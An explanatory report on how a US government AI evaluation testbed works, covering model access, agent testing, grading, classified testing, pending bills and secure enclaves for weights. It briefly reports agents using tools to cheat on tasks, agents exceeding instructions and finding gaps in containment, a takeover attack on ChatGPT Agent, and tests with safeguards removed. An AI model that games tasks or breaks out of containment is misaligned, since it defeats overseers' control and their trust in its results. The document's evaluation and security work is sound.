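# What a government AI evaluation testbed consists of

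## How a government tests an AI model, and what each step requires

An AI evaluation testbed is a facility or standing arrangement for rigorous, repeatable testing of AI models. It includes rooms, computers, software, contracts, test questions and people with permission to read the answers. Governments want testbeds mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them, and officials have similar worries about biology and nuclear weapons. Several bills in the US Congress would fund such testbeds.

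The US government already had some of these components. A component is *in place* if officials can use it on a frontier model with little or no change. It *needs adapting* if the government has something that does a related job. For example, a supercomputer built for physics simulations would have to be adapted to hold a company's model securely. A component is *missing* if no agency has anything close.

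A few public bodies do most government testing of AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, is the US federal government's measurement laboratory. It writes technical standards and does not license products. The office that tests frontier models is part of NIST. The Biden administration set up the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). In June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office changed its name again in autumn 2026, and its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, gives the new abbreviation as CAISSI. Almost all of its published testing work carries the name CAISI.

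The Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which house some of the world's fastest scientific computers and most of the country's expertise in nuclear weapons design. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for the weapons themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks, so it employs people who break into computers as well as people who keep intruders out. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It began building its team in November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to its website.

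Following one test from start to finish shows where each component is used. In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 before its public release and described the procedure in detail. The model is long out of date, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a recent Chinese model, uses much the same set-up.

### Getting hold of the model

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers. To run the model, a computer takes in some text, uses the weights to do arithmetic on it, and produces a reply one fragment at a time. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so the leading American developers usually keep theirs private and sell access through an interface.

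Evaluators can either send questions to computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, or obtain the model's weights and run it themselves. In July 2026, CAISI queried models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud services, and ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. Z.ai lets anyone download the weights for GLM-5.2, and CAISI got them from the sharing site Hugging Face.

Testers could not download o1. They needed OpenAI's consent to test it and had access for a limited period. The first component of a testbed is therefore access to models, which CAISI obtains through voluntary agreements with developers. The second is legal protection for the trade secrets that testers see during their work.

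The testers also have to decide which version of the model they want. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they add separate filters that block some inputs and outputs. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past these safeguards, testers need a safeguards-off model, a version whose refusals and filters the developer has reduced or removed. Developers "frequently" supply such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

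A model supplied for testing with reduced safeguards may still have some of them. In its July 2026 capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off, but the refusals trained into the models were still active. Such a model may refuse a task it could have done, in which case its score understates its ability. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested in 2024 also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version.

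A well-equipped testbed needs one version of a model with its safeguards off and another with all of them on, so that evaluators can test the safeguards themselves. GLM-5.2 had refused most requests that were worded in an openly malicious way, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks in building software attacks, it refused none of them.

### Running it

Frontier models run on many specialised processors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on three types of high-end chip (the H200, B200 and B300) and used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its installation worked. Anyone who hosts a model needs a check of this kind, because a faulty set-up can make the model score below its true ability.

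If the model stays on the developer's side, the government needs far less hardware, but it has to send every test question to somebody else's machines. That hardly matters for puzzles anyone can find on the internet, but secret questions can't be sent unless those machines are approved for secret material. Testing with secret questions therefore requires the next component, secure computers. These may be in a secure enclave that the government runs, which is a set of computers kept apart from other networks, with controls on who and what goes in and out. They may instead be in data centres that a commercial cloud company operates for classified government work.

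### Tasks, tools and the effort to bring out ability

Some tests are plain question and answer. The more informative ones treat the model as an agent, that is, a model connected to software through which it can take actions and see what happens. In the o1 test the software worked in a loop:

1. It sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of all steps so far.
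2. It received the model's output and translated it into a command.
3. It executed the command in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and added the result to the record for the next round.

The loop ran until the agent finished or reached its limit. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, file-editing commands and, for cyber tasks, Ghidra, an NSA program for reverse-engineering compiled software.

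This step requires two more components, the evaluation software and the environments in which agents act. A cyber agent needs a target to attack, and the more elaborate targets are cyber ranges, simulated networks on which attacks do no harm. The environment also has to contain the agent. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published advice on incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend single-use machines, strict lists of permitted network connections and a quick way to shut an agent down, because they assume agents will often find any gaps that exist.

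A model's score depends heavily on how well its testers bring out its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. The early o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff first ran a "development set" of tasks, read the results by hand and adjusted the prompts and environments. When they ran the full set of evaluations, they found that some faults remained, so they went back to the development set and then ran everything again. CAISI found that scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

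Test results also depend on the budget for each task. For some tasks in 2026, CAISI allowed the model a million tokens (fragments of text), counting its output in full and its input at a discount. In 2024 the two institutes spent much less per task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that their results might understate what o1 could do. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, particularly after a short test. The institutes wrote that longer, better-resourced evaluations would support clearer conclusions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to give the government a voluntary 30-day window, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

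### Grading the answers

Some tasks take little work to grade. US AISI tested o1 on the 40 puzzles in Cybench, a public collection from hacking competitions. In each puzzle, the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. The agent had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds is reasonable here, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

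Forty puzzles is a small sample, though. The institutes calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation across *N* tasks by √(*N* − 1). For a score of 45% on 40 tasks, this comes to about 8 percentage points, only slightly less than o1's ten-point lead.

A percentage also means little to an official who has never seen the puzzles. UK AISI had specialists rate the difficulty of its own 47 cyber challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. With ten attempts, o1 solved 79% of the challenges rated "technical non-expert" and 46% of those rated "cybersecurity apprentice". The best comparison model solved 90% and 46%. These results are easier to act on and give a less dramatic picture of o1 than the Cybench score.

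Other answers need a person or an AI model to judge them. CAISI uses AI models to grade whether a reply to a dangerous biology question complies with the request and how much detail it gives, but it states that this benchmark does not measure accuracy. Biologists have to judge whether the instructions would work, and sometimes they need laboratory tests to do so.

Experts also read the transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. For o1, cyber specialists from US AISI, CISA and the NSA reviewed them and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong. Transcripts can also expose false successes. CAISI has found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat, and it built software to search its old transcripts for cases of this. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)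 that a check on whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, will miss a huge mistake the agent made on the way.

No single agency employs all the experts needed. Since November 2024 the office has chaired a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), to which other departments lend specialists and technical infrastructure. Its first members included the NSA, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, according to NIST, the task force had participants from more than ten agencies.

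### Reporting the results

Testers share their findings with the developer first, or at least early. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their initial findings before o1 was released. When testers find a specific flaw, they and the developer can resolve it quickly. In July 2025, CAISI found an attack that could take over ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. During a longer project on biological safeguards that summer, OpenAI and UK AISI staff met roughly once a week.

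The results officials receive are only measurements. The two institutes wrote that nobody should take their o1 results as an indication of whether the model was safe or fit for release. Somebody else has to weigh the findings and decide what to do, so the body that runs a testbed also needs a clear line of communication to those decision-makers. There is disagreement about which body that should be.

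The government may publish none of its results. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The GLM-5.2 assessment is nevertheless dated July. By November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

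### Why a test of a commercial model can be secret

The US government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance is an official finding that a person may see information up to a given level. It follows a background investigation that can take many months. The holder must also need the particular information for their work. Some intelligence carries further restrictions, and people may handle it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). This is a government-accredited room or building with controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping. A separate law treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created.

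The Cybench puzzles are public, but other test material can be sensitive. If officials test whether a model could help someone past a difficult step in building a weapon, the question itself reveals which step is difficult. The answer key is more sensitive still, because it confirms which replies are correct. Results can be sensitive even when the questions are harmless, for instance if they show that a model on general sale can defeat a defence that government networks rely on. In all these cases, the model itself may be an ordinary commercial product.

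When the test questions are classified, nearly everything used with them is classified too, including the computer that runs the model, the sandbox, the transcripts and the grader's notes. Testers cannot send the questions to the developer's ordinary servers, so the model has to run on machines approved for classified work. For a closed model, this means putting the weights, the company's most closely guarded asset, on those machines.

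Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of frontier models. NIST says CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* goes further, reporting that the tests will take place in such environments. The agreements permit this testing, but it also requires accredited rooms with enough approved computers to run a frontier model, and people with security clearances who know what to ask it.

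## What the bills mean by a testbed

US law already has a provision on AI testbeds in subsection (g) of 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, part of the statute that governs NIST. Senators seeking to amend it in 2023 described it as a "requirement" for NIST's director to establish testbeds for developing and testing trustworthy AI. Such a requirement does not itself provide computers, secret test questions or cleared staff. Sen. Luján's office argued in the *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) that there was "a critical need for resources and government capacity" to test AI systems. Members of Congress have since proposed several ways to meet that need, and they have meant quite different things by a testbed.

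### The TEST AI Act and its three versions

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, and five colleagues introduced the *TEST AI Act of 2023* (S. 3162) in October 2023. The bill would have rewritten subsection (g) to require NIST to establish testbeds in coordination with the Department of Energy. Staff there would have worked on guardrails for AI, examined how people might misuse it, and looked for the conditions in which it fails.

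The Secretaries of Commerce and Energy would also have had to sign a memorandum of understanding giving NIST and other agencies access to the Energy Department's "resources, personnel, and facilities". This access is the most useful part of the bill for anyone who wants to test a model on weapons questions, because the Energy Department has the weapons scientists and the big computers. Agencies would have used it to establish testbeds, "including a classified testbed as necessary", to prevent misuse of AI, particularly in the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They would also have used it to assess the risk of misuse each year and to support federal oversight of AI, including its commercial uses.

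The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the entire text in December 2024. The substitute has a definition of a testbed, which the first version lacked: a "facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous and replicable testing of tools and technologies", for judging how they function, how well they perform and how secure they are. It also made the bill a good deal weaker:

- The duty to establish testbeds became a pilot programme to find out whether testbeds were feasible and advisable, although NIST and the Energy Department still had to set up at least one.
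- The "primary focus" became AI systems that federal agencies use or are considering for use.
- The yearly misuse assessments and the support for oversight of commercial AI disappeared.
- The memorandum had to guarantee access for NIST alone, with no mention of other agencies.
- The pilot and the memorandum would both have ended seven years after enactment.

The committee would also have repealed subsection (g), so after seven years NIST would have had no testbed provision unless Congress passed a new one.

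The focus on federal use is less restrictive than it seems, because agencies buy frontier models from the same companies as everyone else and a "primary" focus leaves room for others. But it changes what testers look for. An agency that buys a chatbot wants to know whether it is reliable and whether outsiders can tamper with it, whereas a weapons specialist wants to know what a stranger could do with it. The substitute kept the classified testbed for concerns like the weapons specialist's, but tied it to "cybersecurity, data, and network vulnerabilities" that could create serious risks, with weapons proliferation as an example. That wording fits such concerns poorly, because a model that explains a difficult step in weapon design may simply be answering questions as its developer trained it to, with no vulnerability in the usual sense.

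Luján and four colleagues tried again in May 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *S. 1633* (2025), under which NIST would run a pilot that uses testbeds to develop measurement standards. According to PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025*, the standards would apply to AI systems that federal agencies use, and a new AI Testing Working Group would advise on them. NIST would have two years to develop the testbeds and demonstrate the standards. It would then have 180 days from the first demonstration to report to Congress, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Sen. Durbin's office (2025) presented the bill as a way to "codify the ongoing collaboration" between NIST and the Energy Department. The sponsors had wanted testbeds in 2023 to prevent misuse, but by 2025 they wanted them mainly to write better standards.

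### The joint programme in S. 3952 and the House draft

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) gives the most detailed account of a testbed's work. Republican Todd Young introduced it in February 2026 with Democrat Maria Cantwell and two others. Its definition starts from the same "facility or mechanism" and adds "virtual or otherwise", so a testbed needs no building of its own. Testing must be "transparent" as well as rigorous and replicable. The bill adds trustworthiness and usability to the list of qualities to evaluate and drops security.

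NIST and the Energy Department would have a year to set up a joint testbed programme, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. They could use the computers, testbeds and expertise of the national laboratories and of private companies. They would have to write automated, reproducible tests, work out how much computing power testing needs, which the sponsors left open, and look for ways to reduce it. Companies could volunteer their models for testing.

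Testers would have to give priority to security vulnerabilities, using classified testbeds at the national laboratories "if necessary". The priorities include autonomous offensive cyber abilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Officials would also have to consider whether their tests apply to models that are trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and might help someone create a pandemic. These requirements are much closer to frontier testing than the 2024 substitute. They are also hard to reconcile with the definition, because testing on secret questions in a closed laboratory can be transparent only to the people allowed inside.

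Two clauses would affect the programme's daily work. Under the first, the Energy Department could lend its laboratories' resources to NIST only under a reimbursement agreement, and NIST could not spend the Energy Department's money. The bill lets "the Secretary" waive reimbursement but does not specify which secretary. Under the second, only NIST and the company could see material that the company marks as confidential. Read literally, this would exclude Energy Department staff, who are supposed to run the programme jointly with NIST and may be hosting the test.

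Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included most of this programme in section 401 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft they released in June. The draft fixes both clauses by letting the Secretary of Commerce waive reimbursement and letting all of the programme's staff see confidential material. The definitions at the front of the draft include "frontier model" but not "testbed". Like S. 3952, the draft would end the programme after seven years. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That money is for the whole centre, and section 401 has no budget of its own.

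### A centre with a budget

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI (H.R. 9363), includes a budget but does not mention a testbed in its June 2026 text. The bill would write CAISI into law as part of NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre's director would set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, under which the centre could run "classified and unclassified evaluations" of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

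Several of the bill's provisions would matter to testers:

- No government body could use information that a developer hands over to regulate that developer's related activities, and publishing the information would need the developer's consent.
- The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
- The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay.
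- The whole section would expire after five years.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money in a separate law. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to risk the bill's progress. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on experts.

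The uncertainty is understandable because the bill leaves out the most expensive components. A centre that queries models on developers' computers might manage on $20 million, but one that hosts frontier models on its own classified machines would need more.

### Compulsory testing

The proposals so far all depend on developers volunteering their models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would instead require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a programme of standardised and classified testing at the Energy Department before deploying them.

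Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) chose the NSA as the tester in their American AI Security Act. The bill dates from 10 November 2026, though Gottheimer announced it in September. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it after substantial changes. The NSA would also receive information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

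The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A shortage of cleared staff or approved computers means less testing under the voluntary proposals, but under this bill it could let a dangerous model reach the public because the review ran out of time. Gottheimer argues for using the government because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. For his bill to work, the government would need more of both than those organisations have.

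### Executive Order 14409

While Congress debated, President Trump set up a narrower scheme by executive order, signing *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Much of the order concerns defending computers. Trump told agencies to strengthen government networks and expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. He told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which criminals use AI to break into computers.

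In section 3, which covers testing, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

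The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The House draft instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which a developer can calculate from its own records. A threshold based on ability requires somebody to run the benchmark first, so the government needs a working testbed before it can determine which models are covered.

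The order does not name the Energy Department and gives NIST only a consulting role. The benchmark covers cyber abilities but not biology or nuclear weapons. Trump attached no new money to the order, which agencies must carry out "subject to the availability of appropriations". He also ruled out using section 3 to require licensing or approval of new models.

### What the texts name and what they leave out

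The table compares four sets of provisions. S. 3952 and section 401 share a column because they are nearly identical. "Not named" means officials would have to rely on some other authority for the component.

| Component | S. 3162, 2024 text | S. 3952 and section 401 | H.R. 9363 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | NIST and Energy | NIST and Energy, with the National Science Foundation | CAISI, inside NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA; NSA decides which models are covered |
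| Secure computers | Energy facilities | Laboratory computers, normally for payment | Not named | Not named |
| Classified commercial cloud | Not named | Not named, though private computers are allowed | Not named | Not named |
| Access to models | Not named | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Protection for developers' secrets | Not named | Exempt from public records requests; limits on who may see them | Same exemption; no release without consent; no use in regulation | Required, with details left to agencies |
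| Weapons and cyber tests | Classified testbed "as necessary" | Classified testbeds "if necessary" | Classified evaluations | Classified cyber benchmark |
| Evaluation software | Testing tools, in general terms | Automated, reproducible tests | Not named | Not named |
| Testing staff | Energy personnel | Laboratory expertise | Up to 15 specially hired experts, plus ordinary staff | Not named |
| Money | None | None for the testbed programme | $20 million a year | No new money |

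None of these provisions covers security clearances, although every column includes some form of classified testing. They also don't specify whether developers must hand over model weights or a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, though that access largely determines what a test can find.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose that officials sign an access agreement with a developer and use its model from ordinary office laptops. "Mechanism" is broad enough to cover an arrangement without a building, and weak laptops hardly matter when the model runs on the developer's machines. "Equipped" and "replicable" are harder to satisfy. To be equipped, the officials need a set of tests and software to run them. For the testing to be replicable, they need to be able to repeat a test on the same model, but a developer can alter a model on its own servers or end the access. The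 arrangement is a testbed for questions that aren't secret if the agreement fixes the model version and allows repeat runs; otherwise it gives the officials little more than access to the model.

In the reverse case, a supercomputer with no evaluators is a facility, but it is not equipped for testing AI unless someone has prepared it for that. S. 3952 supports this reading, because it lists "advanced computing resources, testbeds, and expertise" as separate things that the programme may use. But if expertise is separate from a testbed, a supercomputer with the right software might count as a testbed even if no one who works there understands the results. The 2024 text of S. 3162 has a similar gap, since its definition does not mention people and its memorandum lists personnel apart from facilities.

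CAISI ran and checked its test of GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. That set-up arguably meets the 2024 definition in full, so NIST could cite it and claim to have established the "one or more testbeds" that S. 3162 required. S. 3952 expressly lets officials use an existing programme. Reusing what works is sensible, but Congress could then pass either bill without causing anyone to build anything. The classified testbed is the part most likely to need building, and it is required only if somebody decides that it is necessary.

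### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by the start of December. H.R. 9363 had gone furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had sent S. 3952 to its Commerce Committee in February. S. 1633 went to the same committee in May 2025, and PolicyRisk still listed it as "introduced" in July 2026. S. 2938 had not passed either. The American AI Security Act was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

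Saxena reports that Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into 11 bills because as many as eight committees would have had jurisdiction over the whole. Roll Call's list of the bills the Science Committee approved in June includes H.R. 9363 but no testbed programme. The draft's rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July. The act relies on independent audits of developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

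Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again. S. 3162 lapsed this way after the Commerce Committee sent its substitute to the full Senate on 17 December 2024, 17 days before the previous Congress ended. LegiPlex's *TEST AI Act of 2025* lists S. 3162 as an earlier filing of S. 1633.

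Two routes remained open in December. Obernolte had said in September that the parts of his package could be recombined for a single floor vote in December. Members could also attach provisions to the annual defence bill, which is how the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill, but mentions no similar effort for testbeds.

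Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Trahan was already reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Executive Order 14409 does not expire when this Congress ends, but a president can revoke it at any time.

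## Secure computers for running frontier models

S. 3952 would let testers use the national laboratories' computers, some of which are easily big enough to run a frontier model. But once officials hold a developer's weights and test the model with secret questions, the computers must also prevent anyone from stealing the weights and keep the questions, answers and results secret, even from the developer. They must also confine the model, which may be attacking simulated networks as part of the test, so that it can't reach real ones.

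Operators build a secure enclave to do several jobs at once, but these jobs can require different protections. A measure that protects a huge file of model weights may do nothing to protect a one-paragraph question.

### How much memory a model takes up

Models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the arithmetic neural networks need. As Guo and Tomlinson explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft guide from NIST and CAISI, the accelerators often have to load the weights again for every token they produce. A disk is far too slow for that, so the weights sit in fast memory packaged with the chips. To see how many chips a model needs, start with:

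memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. A large public model with about 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,050 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights. The H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 GB of memory, and a typical server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 GB. The weights fit on one server but leave only 78 GB free, about 7% of its memory.

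A long agent run can use that up. While a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and in a standard design it grows with each token by:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Suppose a model has 60 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 two-byte numbers per token. Each token then takes up about 0.25 MB of cache, so 78 GB has room for roughly 317,000 tokens, shared among all the runs on the server. If testers make ten attempts at a task at the same time, each agent can keep a record of about 32,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that reads files and tries commands for hours. The real limit varies a lot because many newer models compress the cache, and the serving software also needs memory.

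The memory needed depends just as much on the number of bytes per parameter. At two bytes, the same model needs 2.1 TB, which takes 15 such accelerators and therefore a second server. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes saves memory but rounds the numbers, which can slightly change the model's behavior. Testers should use the format that the developer serves to its customers, as CAISI tried to do with GLM-5.2.

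One or two servers are therefore enough for one copy of a model this size. A full set of tests needs several copies or a lot of time. American developers generally don't publish the size of their closed models, so officials who buy hardware before they have an agreement with a developer have to guess how much they need.

### What each security level resists

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in a study of how to protect model weights from theft. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

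| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
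| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output, specialised hardware at every connection, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. They asked experts to score how feasible each one was for each class of attacker, then assigned the matching defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could plausibly use that method. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for the leading state groups, so a company that worries only about criminals may not have prepared for them.

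The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An SL4 or SL5 label is therefore an informed judgement about an attack that defenders may never have seen.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that engineers could build "today using proven technologies". The 2024 conclusion was mainly about systems that stay connected to the internet, whereas the 2026 design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and runs trained models without training new ones. RAND recommends the design for national security work and urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping,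 so a working facility is still some way off.

A weak government enclave can undo a developer's security. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways attackers obtain weights, and a testbed holds an extra copy. If the developer protects a model at SL3 and the government at SL2, a thief will target the government's copy. Developers can fairly ask for proof that the enclave is secure before they hand over weights, particularly since RAND notes that hackers have badly breached US intelligence agencies. These concerns don't apply to models like GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. For those models, CAISI only has to protect secret test material and contain the agent.

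Official standards are still in draft. In July 2026 NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 standard from an outside task force and a CAISI framework for AI data centre security. Guo and Tomlinson's draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to other work. NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve them, so an agency building a classified enclave may have to decide for itself which of these measures to adopt.

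### Inside an enclave

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has published a detailed design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wrote it for AI companies and wants them to be ready by 2028 or 2029, but much of the design would also suit a testbed.

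The network design has one area inside another. The outer area, where staff do most of their work, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. The inner area, which the draft calls a weight enclave, contains the computers that hold the model weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in the inner area, and nobody can write code there interactively. When an AI model conducts experiments, its commands run in confined environments in the outer area.

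This arrangement fits the loop in agent tests, with the model in the inner area and the sandbox in the outer one. Testers can rewrite prompts and repair faulty tasks without touching the weights. Fine-tuning (training the model further) requires direct access to the weights, so testers would have to get every new piece of code tested and signed first. With a 30-day deadline, they might have time for very little fine-tuning, though they could still do plenty of prompting.

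Thiergart and colleagues put a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave the inner area. Because model weights are far larger than text, a cap can stop the weights from leaving without much affecting the text. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 97 days to copy 1.05 TB, but the line could still carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, far more than testers can read. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, and others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

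A cap can't protect test questions, because a 500-character question would pass through the same line in four milliseconds. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) raises a similar problem with developers' technical know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a screen. Keeping questions and answer keys secret depends much more on who enters the room and what they take out.

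**Access control.** The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected rooms, and an escort for everyone without the highest level of vetting. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others called that unnecessary or unworkable. The people who best understand a model work for its developer, and they may not have permission to enter a testbed's classified room to fix the model if it breaks down.

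**Confidential computing** can help the government hide its questions from the developer and help the developer hide its weights from the government. The data stays encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor, and someone elsewhere can verify that the hardware is running approved software. According to a white paper from Anthropic, engineers can use the technique to protect the user's inputs and outputs, the model, or both. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claims that a developer can keep exclusive control of its weights on a customer's premises while the customer controls the inputs, outputs and logs.

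That is very close to what a testbed needs. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, depend on another processor in the server for part of this protection, and that vendors don't claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. The government's technicians would have physical access to the machine, so the developer would still have to trust them.

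**File transfer.** Test questions, software updates and the model itself have to come in from outside. In the SL5 draft, every incoming file waits in a separate staging area. Software scans it for malicious content, and a person reviews anything flagged. RAND's 2026 design uses data diodes, which physically allow data to move in only one direction.

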